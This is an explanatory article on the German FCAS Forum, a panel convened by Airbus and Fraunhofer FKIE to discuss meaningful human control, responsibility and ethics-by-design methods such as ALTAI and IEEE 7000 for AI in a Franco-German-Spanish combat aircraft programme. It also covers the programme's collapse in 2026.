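# The FCAS Forum on human control and ethics by design in combat AI

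## What is the FCAS Forum, and for whom does it speak?

The FCAS Forum is a German panel of experts on the responsible use of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). FCAS is an air combat programme of France, Germany and Spain. Airbus, the aircraft maker that leads the German part of the programme, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics, set up the panel in 2019. Its German name is AG Technikverantwortung, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology". It publishes its minutes and papers on a website also called "FCAS Forum".

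President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain fly. The plan combined a new crewed fighter with remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside it and may carry sensors or weapons. A network called the combat cloud would share and process data among all aircraft and other units in a mission. The three states wanted the system in service around 2040. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the price at €100 billion. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the joint fighter, so nobody will now build the system in the form the Forum's papers describe.

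### Members and meetings

The panel first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, a web page of agendas and participants, lists 21 people for that day. Seven worked for the German government: five for the defence ministry, one for the Foreign Office and one for the foreign intelligence service (BND). Three worked for Airbus. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and one was a theologian. The founders introduced the panel to the public in an online discussion on 14 May 2020. Janes (2020), a defence publisher, reported that the panel then had 17 experts and would stay in place as long as the programme lasted.

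In the FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Hoke, who then ran Airbus Defence and Space, said Airbus wanted members who could prepare and eventually take decisions on FCAS. That meant the defence ministry, and Airbus was determined to include the Foreign Office as well. It then invited experts from foundations, universities and think tanks. The novelist Nora Bossong and the former military chaplain Hartwig von Schubert joined later. Members are unpaid. In *Defence and responsibility*, a newspaper article of April 2020, the two organisers, Florian Keisinger of Airbus and Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE, wrote that members need not align their views with those of the organisers or their own employers. A Forum text therefore does not become government policy because a general or diplomat has signed it.

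The founders planned two meetings a year. In their March 2023 slides, *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Thomas Grohs counted seven in three and a half years. Grohs was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS.

| Date | Place | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | Bad Aibling | Introductions; decision to work openly and concentrate on engineering |
| April 2020 | online | Decision to concentrate on standards and certification |
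| 2 October 2020 | Berlin | Threats in 2040; values in engineering; how to approach France and Spain |
| 30 April 2021 | online | Airbus engineers' paper on AI; decision to build a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator |
| 1 October 2021 | Berlin | United Nations talks on autonomous weapons; the simulator's scenario |
| 28 October 2022 | Berlin | Humanitarian law and AI; first version of the simulator |
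| 31 March 2023 | Berlin | Threats in 2040; second version of the simulator; an engineering standard for ethical design |

The website has minutes for the last five of these, but none for the online meeting of April 2020. In July 2026 its list still ended with March 2023, and the FCAS Forum's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, still had those minutes at the top. Work continued for a while. In a 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, Koch spoke of the group in the present tense and described research then under way on how a pilot decides and acts in a dilemma. The public record does not make clear whether the full panel met for this or only the engineers.

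### Whose words are they?

*Ethics of defence*, published in the newspaper *Behördenspiegel* in November 2020, is the only one of the main texts that the FCAS Forum signed collectively. The 18 members who signed it included three Airbus employees, a general from the defence ministry and a diplomat. They took a high degree of automation for granted because they thought a European system would be "ineffective, and thus pointless" without it. They asked how an automated decision can remain a human one, and which role in the system must always belong to a person. They left both questions open and described answering them as the panel's purpose.

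*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, the most detailed text on AI, is a white paper by nine Airbus employees. Azzano, Boria and their colleagues organised themselves after the Forum began and wrote from their own views and experience. The panel debated the paper in April 2021 as work in progress. The minutes contain no vote on it, so its recommendations remain those of the nine employees.

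The strongest promises come from the founders' publicity. Airbus' *Future Combat Air System* (2020), the press release for the public launch, quotes Reimund Neugebauer, then president of the Fraunhofer research organisation, on ensuring full human control "at all times and under all circumstances". He was not a member of the panel, and the joint article six months later contained no such guarantee.

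Members and guests have also given their personal views under their own names. The FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* page includes an opinion piece by Bossong, Koch and the air force general Ansgar Rieks, and an interview with the think-tank researcher Ulrike Franke and General Gerald Funke. It also has contributions by two guests of the October 2020 meeting, the BND's president Bruno Kahl and the Catholic military bishop Franz-Josef Overbeck.

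The minutes are the richest source but the hardest to use. They mostly name presenters but not the people who spoke in discussion, and they leave disagreements unresolved. According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), for example, John Reyels of the Foreign Office called for global standards, and an unnamed participant then thought it was perhaps too early for a global solution. The organisers circulated the minutes for approval, which is evidence that they are accurate, but a statement in them shows only that someone at the meeting held that view.

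None of these documents contains a numbered list of principles that the panel adopted. The numbered lists on the website come from individuals, such as Koch's seven "pillars of digitisation" or the four theses on war that the retired American general Ben Hodges presented in 2023. The decisions in Koch and Grohs's slides concern working method. In the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), one participant called for defining clear ethical requirements and handing them to the engineers as an "ethics roadmap". In the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), the members were still asking which tasks humans should take over and where the system needed human control.

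### How independent is the panel?

Airbus called the panel independent when it launched it, but the company was convening the experts who were to judge its own product. Airbus was the prime contractor for FCAS in Germany, and its head of FCAS and its chief architect had permanent seats on the panel. Keisinger, who ran the panel with Koch, was the company's campaign manager for the programme. Hoke said that FCAS would have to be exportable to pay for itself. Fraunhofer had interests of its own, because its defence institutes had joined the FCAS industrial consortium in 2019. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* records that Airbus later contracted the institute, its co-founder on the panel, and a software firm, DMI Solutions, to develop the demonstrator.

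Nothing in the published documents obliges Airbus, its French counterpart Dassault Aviation or the three governments to follow the panel's advice. Reyels told the October 2020 meeting that it would be a disaster if nobody implemented what the group was discussing, which suggests that implementation was not assured. In April 2021, nineteen months after the first meeting, members were still debating what the Forum's task was. The timeline in Koch and Grohs's slides ends with a new technology roadmap due in July 2023, beside which they wrote "Umsetzung der AG-Einsichten?" ("implementation of the group's insights?").

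In response, the founders could point to the published minutes and their choice of members. Anja Dahlmann and Frank Sauer research arms control. The theologian Ellen Ueberschär, in a statement on the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* page, complained that many areas of digitalisation have no independent civic monitoring, and wanted to carry the debate beyond expert circles. When the organisers presented the demonstrator's scenario in October 2021, participants asked what precisely the ethical challenge in it was and why AI was the right tool. They could put these questions to the people designing the system, whom an outside committee might never have met.

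These replies carry some weight, because the forum heard critics and anyone could read about its discussions until 2023. The minutes contain no example of its advice changing a design, though there was little design to change in October 2022, when the programme was still maturing its technologies. Many of the members could fairly be called independent, but the forum itself could not, because it depended on two institutions with a stake in the outcome.

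### A German panel for a three-nation programme

The founders intended from the start to bring in the other partner states. In October 2020 every speaker who addressed the subject favoured including France and Spain, although the engineers did not yet have an official exchange on ethics with either country. Reyels advised against pressing Germany's domestic debate on its partners and thought France would accept guidelines more readily than binding rules. Reyels also did not want France and Germany to present Spain with a finished product.

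The published participant lists show little Spanish or French involvement in the Forum. Colonel Luis Villar, head of the Spanish defence ministry's FCAS office, attended on 1 October 2021 as the first Spanish participant. According to the minutes (FCAS Forum, 2021), Spain intended to take a larger part in the discussion, but the lists for 2022 and 2023 contain no Spanish official. No French ministry or research institute appears on any of the published lists, and neither does Dassault. Members heard in 2021 that France had its own procedures and formats for the subject. One of these was a defence ethics committee. In 2020 an unnamed participant had estimated that defence ministry staff made up about 80 per cent of that committee, which would make the German panel the more open of the two. French views may have reached the Forum indirectly through Airbus, whose employees in France and Germany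 had been discussing the same questions with each other.

The few participants from institutions outside Germany included a researcher at ETH Zürich, a professor from Vienna and General Hodges. The Forum's publications therefore reflect a largely German discussion, with strong participation by the German state, about an aircraft that three countries were to share.

### The end of the joint fighter

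On 8 June 2026 officials in Berlin and Paris announced that Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had given up the fighter. Airbus and Dassault could not agree on who should lead, and the two air forces wanted different aircraft. Merz had said that the German air force did not need a plane that could carry nuclear weapons or operate from aircraft carriers. The Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, complained that the firms' interests had come before Europe's security, as Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'* reported the next day.

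The combat cloud, which links aircraft and drones, would continue as a European system, according to a German official quoted in AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), who called it the "actual core of FCAS". Rinke's sources expected the remaining parts to keep the FCAS name, a compromise that Rinke described as mainly symbolic. Funding was less certain. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts would end in 2026, and that German and Spanish companies were asking their governments to keep paying for work on a fighter.

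In November, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reported that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, would decide on a direction for a successor by the end of March 2027. Germany may join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft is due in 2035. It may instead start a new European project with Spain and perhaps the Swedish company Saab, with delivery in the early 2040s. Pistorius has ruled out a purely German fighter.

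The Forum's subject has narrowed less than these events might suggest. A year before the break, DGAP's *How FCAS Can Move Forward* (2025), a memo from the German Council on Foreign Relations, observed that Airbus presented FCAS as battle management and did not necessarily put a fighter at its centre. Fraunhofer has also kept the Forum's vocabulary. Its undated page *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* gives "ethical and legal compliance by design" as a goal for future systems. But in 2020 Keisinger and Koch made the new crewed fighter the starting point of all further planning, on the premise that human decisions would remain pivotal in every mission. That fighter has since been dropped, so planning can no longer start from it.

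### Military and legal terms

The Forum's discussions rely on a few terms that Azzano and colleagues define in their white paper. The *targeting cycle* has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect a possible target, establish what and where it is, and follow it. A person or machine then selects the target and a weapon. After the attack, the result is checked. AI can assist at any step, and the ethical stakes rise sharply between tracking an object and attacking it.

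*International humanitarian law*, also known as the law of armed conflict, limits what armed forces may do at each step. Its principle of distinction requires them to tell combatants from civilians. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Rules of engagement* are military orders stating when, where and how force may be used in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids.

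The terms in, on and out of the *loop* describe the human's role in a decision. Suppose a remote carrier finds a missile launcher. With a human in the loop, a person decides on the attack and carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system decides and attacks while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and attacks, and no one can stop it. A single mission may combine these arrangements. For instance, software may search for launchers unaided while a pilot approves each shot.

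A *lethal autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States do not agree on an exact definition, which Azzano and colleagues thought made such weapons hard to ban.

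## What does the Forum mean by human control and responsibility?

Forum participants broadly agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but differed over how much a person must see, decide and be able to stop. Their usual term was *meaningful human control*, which requires a person to have enough information, time and power to intervene that the use of force remains that person's decision.

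The theologian Ellen Ueberschär gives the strictest reading in her undated essay *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde* ("On peace ethics, political dilemmas and human dignity"), where she rules out any use of the technology until someone can seriously guarantee human control in every process. The loosest reading is in the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), which records the answer that the human role depends heavily on the operation.

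| Date | Who | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Keisinger and Koch | People must set up automated systems so that they keep meaningful control "at all times" |
| May 2020 | Reimund Neugebauer, Fraunhofer | How can engineers ensure full control "at all times and under all circumstances"? |
| October 2020 | Thomas Grohs, Airbus | The operator has ultimate control and responsibility; digital tools only give support |
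| November 2020 | 18 panel members jointly | How can an automated decision remain a human one? |
| By April 2021 | Azzano and colleagues | Control in or on the loop at "cardinal design points" |
| October 2021 | Unnamed participants | A person must make the call to use lethal force, but need not interact with the machine in every action |
| October 2022 | Unnamed participants | The machine can take over more or less, depending on the context |
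| Undated | Ueberschär | No use without a guarantee of meaningful control in all processes |

In the launch statement from Fraunhofer FKIE, Neugebauer wanted the panel to work out how a system could meet the military demands of the century and still remain under full human control. He was posing a question rather than guaranteeing such control. Keisinger and Koch put much the same question on the Forum's website, and neither text contains an answer.

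In a newspaper article of April 2020, Keisinger and Koch had already sketched an account of human control that requires less of the pilot than Neugebauer's words suggest. They called responsibility "more fundamental" than whether a person is in or on the loop. They thought automated decisions could be justifiable where people react too slowly or face too much data, provided that people wrote the rules beforehand and could judge whether those rules suited the mission. On this view, a pilot exercises control partly by choosing to use the system and by configuring it. This does not settle what the pilot can still do once an attack has begun.

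The Airbus engineers did not say which design points were cardinal. Azzano and colleagues listed weapon release, the loss of a data link, the recovery of armed drones and unplanned targets among the situations that still needed a definition of human control, though these are when that control matters most. They expected sub-functions to become increasingly autonomous but wanted a "European way" that would keep "the overall system" under an informed and accountable operator. Bossong, General Rieks and Koch also used "European way" in the title of their opinion piece for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The FCAS Forum describes the piece as a case for "ethics by design", the practice of building ethical and legal requirements into the engineering from the start.

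*Scenarios of Interaction*, a University of Bonn project page on autonomous weapons, criticises this kind of language because talk of meaningful human control calms public debate while its criteria often stay vague. Koch partly agreed, telling *Ethics and Armed Forces* in 2024 that the term was as open to interpretation as any legal one. In the same interview, Rieks defended the term as a middle course between banning AI from weapons and using it without limits. The Bonn criticism fits the Forum's texts, since none of the positions in the table specifies how much time operators need, what they must know, or how late they must be able to call off an attack.

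### Why must a person answer for an attack?

Bishop Overbeck made the moral case in October 2020, warning that a human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system, according to the FCAS Forum's minutes. Under full autonomy, he said, no one would feel responsible because no one would have a clear share of the responsibility. He also said that killing a human being was never legitimate, especially if nobody could answer for it. Taken literally, that would rule out armed force. His argument about autonomy depends only on the narrower claim that it is a further wrong when no one answers for a killing.

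Koch told the same meeting that only free beings can bear responsibility and know the limits of their knowledge, and that engineers must therefore treat responsibility as a design principle. The FCAS Forum's home page lists a radio interview with him titled "Nur Menschen können etwas verantworten" ("Only people can answer for something"). Another participant in October 2020 said that a human operator can apply a personal ethic, but that nobody can attribute virtues to an algorithm.

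The legal argument appears a year later in the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2021, which state that accountability cannot pass to a system. States are responsible for complying with international law, and courts must be able to hold individuals accountable for violations. The participants then asked how responsibility is divided between the manufacturer and the operator, but did not settle the question.

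This shows that a machine cannot take the blame for an unlawful attack, but not that a person must approve every shot or that someone will be at fault whenever something goes wrong. A state might owe compensation for a mistaken strike even if the pilot, the programmer and the commander all acted reasonably. Koch said in 2024 that responsibility lies with the people who use, build and design the machine. That addresses Overbeck's worry only if investigators can later establish which of them decided what.

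Some objections would remain even if the chain of responsibility were perfect. Ueberschär described death by algorithm as the ultimate degradation of a human being and doubted that engineers could build respect for dignity into a machine. Frank Sauer, the panel's arms control researcher, applied the point to enemy soldiers, whom an army may lawfully kill. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* ("Three theses on the national regulation of autonomy in weapon systems"), he conceded that it may make no difference to the dead whether a person or an algorithm killed them. He was concerned about the society that allows algorithms to kill, because it no longer burdens its conscience with the killing. The chapter appeared in *Bundeswehr of the Future*, an anthology by Lammert and Koch that the Forum presented in March 2023.

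### Automation, autonomy and the kind of target

Several members preferred the term "automation" to "autonomy". In the FCAS Forum's October 2020 discussion, a contribution from the perspective of the German armed forces stressed that the two must be distinguished. Soldiers can no longer control current systems simply by hand, so a high degree of automation is already normal. In 2024 Koch asked whether anyone would call a coffee machine autonomous because it makes coffee unaided. Rieks told the journal Ethics and Armed Forces that 100 per cent automation is autonomy, but that 98 per cent is only a high degree of automation. Below 100 per cent, he said, a human decision is always involved.

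Under this definition, almost no weapon is autonomous if a commander's decision to switch it on counts as the missing two per cent, even if the weapon then selects many targets by itself. The interviewer had cited the International Committee of the Red Cross, which considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A ship's missile defence in automatic mode would meet that definition. A promise not to build autonomous weapons therefore means little unless the speaker defines "autonomous".

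Sauer thought it misguided to try to separate automatic, automated and autonomous weapons. He argued that nearly every weapon will soon be able to select and attack targets alone at the push of a button, and that in a networked system this ability may not belong to any single aircraft. He proposed asking instead which human or machine does which task, when and where. This question is more useful for FCAS, because its sensors and weapons are spread over many aircraft. In 2021 a Forum participant similarly suggested identifying the decision points in a mission first and only then choosing where to put AI.

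In October 2020, Koch also distinguished between autonomous weapons for use against machines and those for use against people. A person often has no time to respond manually to a fast autonomous weapon, so he wanted to establish which tasks a defender may delegate. He also thought that systems based on deep learning, which can classify an object but not explain why, should not simply select or attack targets. In the discussion, one participant described drone-safe airspace as a major German concern and said that ultimately only destroying the drone would help. Another said that mines are autonomous weapons too, and that the ethics depend on the application.

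The case for automated defence against an incoming missile is strong because nobody is on board. The line is harder to draw for the Russian SA-22 air defence truck in the Forum's simulator, because destroying it is likely to kill its crew. Sauer drew the line according to what a weapon targets. He argued that the German armed forces should give up weapons that aim only at people, for example by face, body temperature or gait, but could use others against military objects under effective human control. His rule would allow a machine to kill people inside a vehicle, but only if a person were in control of the attack.

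### Is Patriot a good precedent?

In October 2022, participants in the FCAS Forum pointed for reassurance to Patriot, an American air defence system that Germany also uses. According to the minutes, it had worked with automation for 30 years without significant issues, and humans performed its critical functions. The claim appears again in the Forum's minutes of March 2023.

It overlooks two friendly-fire shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. In 2005 the Defense Science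 Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

In the Tornado case, a human did perform the critical function. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but they relied on a classification they had little means of checking. They meant to hit a machine and killed allies, so Koch's distinction between machines and people protects no one if the system misidentifies the object. Patriot still shows that armed forces can accept automation against missiles that arrive too fast for manual defence, but it does not support the idea that a human at the firing switch settles the ethical question.

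Sauer also cited Patriot, but as a weapon in which Germany already uses autonomy to select and attack targets. This conflicts with the Forum's statement that humans perform the critical functions. The two accounts probably differ because crews can run Patriot in different modes, only some of which leave them the decision to fire.

### Three to five seconds

A pilot would have far less time than the Patriot crew. The first sketch of the simulator, which the organisers presented in April 2021, gave its user 30 seconds to judge a target. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, a participant called this very unrealistic for an aircraft, where the usual time was around 3 to 5 seconds. The SA-22 launcher takes 4 to 6 seconds to fire after acquiring a target, so a pilot who starts to think only once it has acquired the aircraft may finish just as it fires. Participants also considered it rather unlikely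 that a pilot could give the ground five minutes of undivided attention beforehand.

Participants at the April meeting proposed designing the system to give the operator more time. Satellites, radar aircraft and ground stations would gather information earlier, and software would process it before the pilot had to choose. Participants also expected automation to take over most of the flying, which would free the pilot's attention. The machine would sort large numbers of possible targets and leave the ambiguous ones to the human. Rieks later used this idea to argue against banning AI, saying that people can stay in the loop because software can keep up with the pace of battle.

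A second answer appears in the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2021. When asked where the AI would work and how humans could oversee it, the presenters replied that most answers depended on factors known before the mission. Planning, training and rules of engagement would therefore set the limits. Someone also conceded that operators cannot be expected to oversee every AI process during a mission.

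Giving the pilot information earlier affects control differently from setting the system's limits earlier. The better-prepared pilot still decides whether to attack a particular launcher. But when limits are set earlier, a planner decides what kind of object the system may attack, and the system applies that decision to a launcher the planner has never seen. If the pilot has five seconds to stop the attack, the planner may have made the only considered human judgement.

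### Can someone control an attack in advance?

Koch's best example is a frigate attacked by missiles that skim the sea. The crew see them so late that the defence must run fully automatically. Even so, he told Ethics and Armed Forces, the commander switches it on deliberately, and would not do so in Kiel harbour during the city's sailing festival. Other people have already set its parameters. Koch says the real decisions are made "further back", in mission planning, software development and research.

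This is plausibly control over the particular attack, because the commander knows a good deal about it beforehand. At sea, a fast object flying low towards the ship is almost certainly a missile, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. Conditions will probably not change much in the minutes the system runs. The commander does not need to see each missile to know what the system will do to it.

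A mobile launcher on land offers no such certainty. The SA-22 resembles civilian construction vehicles, its crew can cover it with a tarpaulin, and planners cannot know in advance who will be near it when it is attacked. They can prevent many unlawful attacks by forbidding attacks near a hospital or limiting the area and duration of a search, but someone must still apply distinction and proportionality to the particular vehicle and judge whether attacking it is lawful.

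Sauer reached a similar result with the same example. He wrote that a frigate's crew can have effective control without constantly intervening, but that when infantry in a town use a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, a human must select and engage the target for ethical and legal reasons. In his account, the operator must understand the situation, foresee the weapon's effects and be able to manage the weapon at any time, and investigators must be able to trace the effects back to a person. He expressly distinguished this from remote control. Koch drew a general lesson from the frigate, that responsibility lies with people further back, but did not limit it with a second case like Sauer's.

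Anja Dahlmann, the panel's other arms control specialist, led the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). A participant recommended iPRAW's scenario work in April 2021. In *Focus on Human Control* (2019), iPRAW called for control both by design and in use, so that operators understand the situation and can intervene. Good planning would only partly meet this requirement.

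The option to intervene also depends on a working connection. Rieks acknowledged in 2024 that electronic warfare and cyberattacks can cut the data link to a drone, and gave this as a reason for keeping an experienced pilot in a crewed aircraft at the centre of FCAS. Participants had asked in 2022 what would happen if communications failed, but the minutes contain no answer. Without the joint fighter, planners must now decide where to place that pilot.

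### Deference and blame

Even an operator with time to intervene may accept the machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a test of this using a simulated drone. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify an unmarked one from memory and choose whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion and let them reconsider. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answer, and the share of correct answers fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Trained pilots might have resisted better, but the Patriot crew in 2003 had training that taught them to trust the system.

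The Forum's members put much of their hope in training. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) suggests that the kind of training may matter. In its experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators defer to it more.

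The FCAS Forum's minutes from October 2021 record a warning that people tend to treat a 90 per cent probability as if the target were certain. The German air force had also told the organisers that recognising the simulator's target without AI was hopeless. That is a good reason to use AI, but it also means that the operator cannot check the result by looking at the same picture. Checking it would require another source, such as intercepted radar signals, which the developers were considering.

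Rieks described a test in which the air force used AI to plan operations, and the operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. This did not fully reassure him, because he thought a good adviser should sometimes surprise the people it advises. He wanted the AI to show how certain it was, and he wanted humans to always be able to override it.

Operators may also take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The Forum's October 2021 minutes come close to putting operators in this position. According to the minutes, rules of engagement will never set a percentage for confirming a target, operators "have to be sure", and the person acting is legally responsible. They also include the admission that operators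 cannot fully oversee the AI.

Rieks recognised that it is unfair that an operator who follows bad advice will be told that an experienced soldier should have known better, while one who rejects good advice will be told that he ignored an excellent system. He pointed to aviation, where engineers make failures of critical parts extremely unlikely and insurance covers the rest. Insurance can compensate the victims of a mistaken attack, but it cannot settle whether anyone committed a crime, and Rieks accepted that the aviation model becomes difficult to apply to a system of systems. When someone asked in March 2023 who is responsible if the human in the loop errs, the answer was that there would be an investigation and that the failure could lie anywhere in the chain of command. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, responsible systems are possible if people have proper guidance and "the will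 to endure unavoidable errors".

An operator with the right to override a machine must still judge when to use it. Rieks praised the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, a choice he thought the machine would almost certainly have rejected. He also recalled the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which the aircraft's warning systems would have prevented had a controller not intervened, and concluded that people should take second place in cases of doubt. A pilot with five seconds to decide would have to recognise whether the situation was more like the first case or the second.

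## How are ethical requirements to be built into the system, and what did the trial show?

Engineers need requirements they can build and test. The demand that a pilot keep meaningful control leaves open what the pilot's screen should show and what an uncrewed aircraft should do when its data link fails. Ethics by design is supposed to turn such demands into specific requirements. The Forum discussed a European questionnaire and an engineering standard for doing this, and its organisers built a simulator in which users judge an AI's target identifications.

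### The white paper and the European questionnaire

Azzano and colleagues selected eight uses of AI in FCAS for their white paper, a list they considered representative but not complete. They thought that three were ethically relatively uncritical, but that the other five could become critical if people misused them or controlled them too loosely.

| Use | What the AI would do | Ethical assessment |
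|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission and revise the plan in flight | May become critical |
| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find and identify possible targets | May become critical |
| Situational awareness | Assemble a common picture of the tactical situation | May become critical |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft | May become critical |
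| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and help to aim weapons | May become critical |
| Cyber security and resilience | Detect anomalies and attacks on networks | Relatively uncritical |
| Operator training | Help to train the system's operators | Relatively uncritical |
| Reduced life-cycle cost | Analyse production, maintenance and logistics data | Relatively uncritical |

The engineers warned against strictly dividing the eight uses into harmless and dangerous ones, because the uses depend on one another. Planning software, for instance, may draw directly on the common picture of the situation, so an error there could enter the plan before anyone has looked at it. Operator training also looks less harmless than the table suggests, since the Forum relied on it to teach operators how far to trust the AI's advice.

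The engineers then applied two of the seven chapters of ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, to target recognition. ALTAI is a questionnaire by the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the chapters they chose cover transparency and accountability. They found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable. In their executive summary they claim "full applicability", which this test can't support. FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the slides for the panel, more accurately describes ALTAI as "partially applied". The engineers left the chapters on human oversight and technical robustness for later, although these bear most directly on whether a pilot can stop an attack and whether an enemy can fool the software. They also wrote comments and recommendations on each question, but the published white paper is a shortened version without them.

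The slides and the minutes both put the number of questions in ALTAI at 131. According to the white paper, that was the number in the expert group's initial list, before the final version of July 2020.

According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, one participant objected in April 2021 that the list was too generic to produce any "ethics by design" and applied just as well to Facebook or self-driving cars. The sample questions on the slides support the objection. One is whether independent third parties can audit the system. An engineer can answer "yes" without learning which data the aircraft must record, how long the air force must keep them, or which outsiders may see secret files.

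The participant proposed studying individual uses in detail with everyone concerned, including the pilots, to design the organisation as well as the technology. Others added that the analysis had to cover mission conditions, such as whether civilians were likely to be present. They said it also had to allow for AI spread across the fighter, the uncrewed aircraft and the combat cloud, and for at least two major leaps in technology before FCAS entered service. The participant still thought ALTAI could help. Engineers may well use it to catch something they have forgotten, but it does not specify what to build.

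### From values to requirements

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, had presented a more demanding method, *value-based engineering*, to the panel in October 2020. It became the core of IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the standard in September 2021. In a conference paper that year, she argued that ready-made lists of values overlook what is ethically relevant, so her method starts with a particular system and the people it affects.

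Engineers first decide where the system begins and ends, and describe how and where people will use it. They then bring in stakeholders, both those who will operate the system and those it will affect indirectly. The stakeholders consider the system's benefits and harms (utilitarianism), its effect on its users' character (virtue ethics), and the principles they would want everyone to follow (duty ethics). According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, Spiekermann told the panel that this often produces up to 200 values.

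A specialist called a value lead groups these values under a few core values, which management then ranks. For each core value the engineers write *ethical value requirements*, which must be specific enough to test. They ask what might prevent the system from meeting each requirement and design safeguards to match the risk. A register records the decisions, so that auditors can later see what the engineers promised and why.

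Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023), in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, worked through the example of a German anti-aircraft tank converted into an uncrewed robot. They derived the requirement that a person must authorise fire from the core value of human dignity. To meet this requirement, the system might show the operator the probability that the target is legitimate, a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful, and a button to authorise the attack. The developers would then have to show that the countdown is also correct for data that is new to the software.

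The next table applies the same steps to an uncrewed FCAS aircraft that searches for air defence vehicles. The example is invented because the Forum published no such derivation.

| Step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| System | The recognition software, its sensors, the data link and the pilot's display |
| Stakeholders | Pilots, commanders, military lawyers, technicians and people living in the area of operations |
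| Core value | Human dignity |
| Meaning in this system | A person decides on each attack and has good grounds for the decision |
| Ranking | Dignity comes before speed, so the aircraft may let a target escape |
| Ethical value requirement | The pilot sees the evidence for and against an identification before confirming it |
| Threats | The data link fails, or the pilot confirms out of habit |
| System requirements | The aircraft does not attack without a current confirmation; simulator tests include false identifications, and engineers count how many the pilots reject |

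An engineer can build what the last row describes, and the product can fail the test, which is a real advance on the questionnaire. But the outcome depends heavily on who writes the requirement. In Hofstetter and Verbovszky's example, an accurate countdown would satisfy the requirement even if it hurried the operator into pressing the button. The illustration above includes a requirement for evidence only because its author chose to add one. The standard cannot ensure that engineers choose well, but it makes their choices easier to criticise by requiring them to be recorded.

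The panel raised several objections in October 2020. Participants thought that people from any culture could follow the process but would arrive at different values. One expected another "industry list", compiled from personal values, and thought it easier to stick to virtues because values are so volatile. Others asked how the method would cope with unforeseen events and with limits on time and money. The replies were that managers could revise priorities through the register and sign the decisions jointly, and that nobody could build an ethically perfect product anyway.

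Spiekermann also asked whether FCAS was for protection or for power, and was told it needed both. That answer doesn't settle how to rank the values, which matters because a designer who puts protection first may accept losing a target when a designer who puts power first would not. Governments would have to decide the ranking before engineers could apply the method.

### Does the standard fit weapons?

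Koch wanted to apply the IEEE standard to FCAS while it was still a draft. He and Grohs list a workshop on it with Spiekermann in February 2021 and a three-day training course in March 2023. By October 2022, however, the FCAS Forum's minutes recorded a warning that the standard might not be fully applicable. Participants hoped there might be another standard in the IEEE 7000 series that they could help shape.

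The FCAS Forum's minutes of March 2023 give one reason for this doubt, that the standard's drafters initially conceived it for non-military use. The minutes mention further reasons, but neither they nor Koch's slides from the meeting specify them. Hofstetter and Verbovszky disagreed with the Forum and considered the standard fully applicable to defence, although they reported that a vote on this among members of the standards body had been very close. Hofstetter had a professional interest in the answer because she was the value lead of GhostPlay, a military AI project with Bundeswehr funding.

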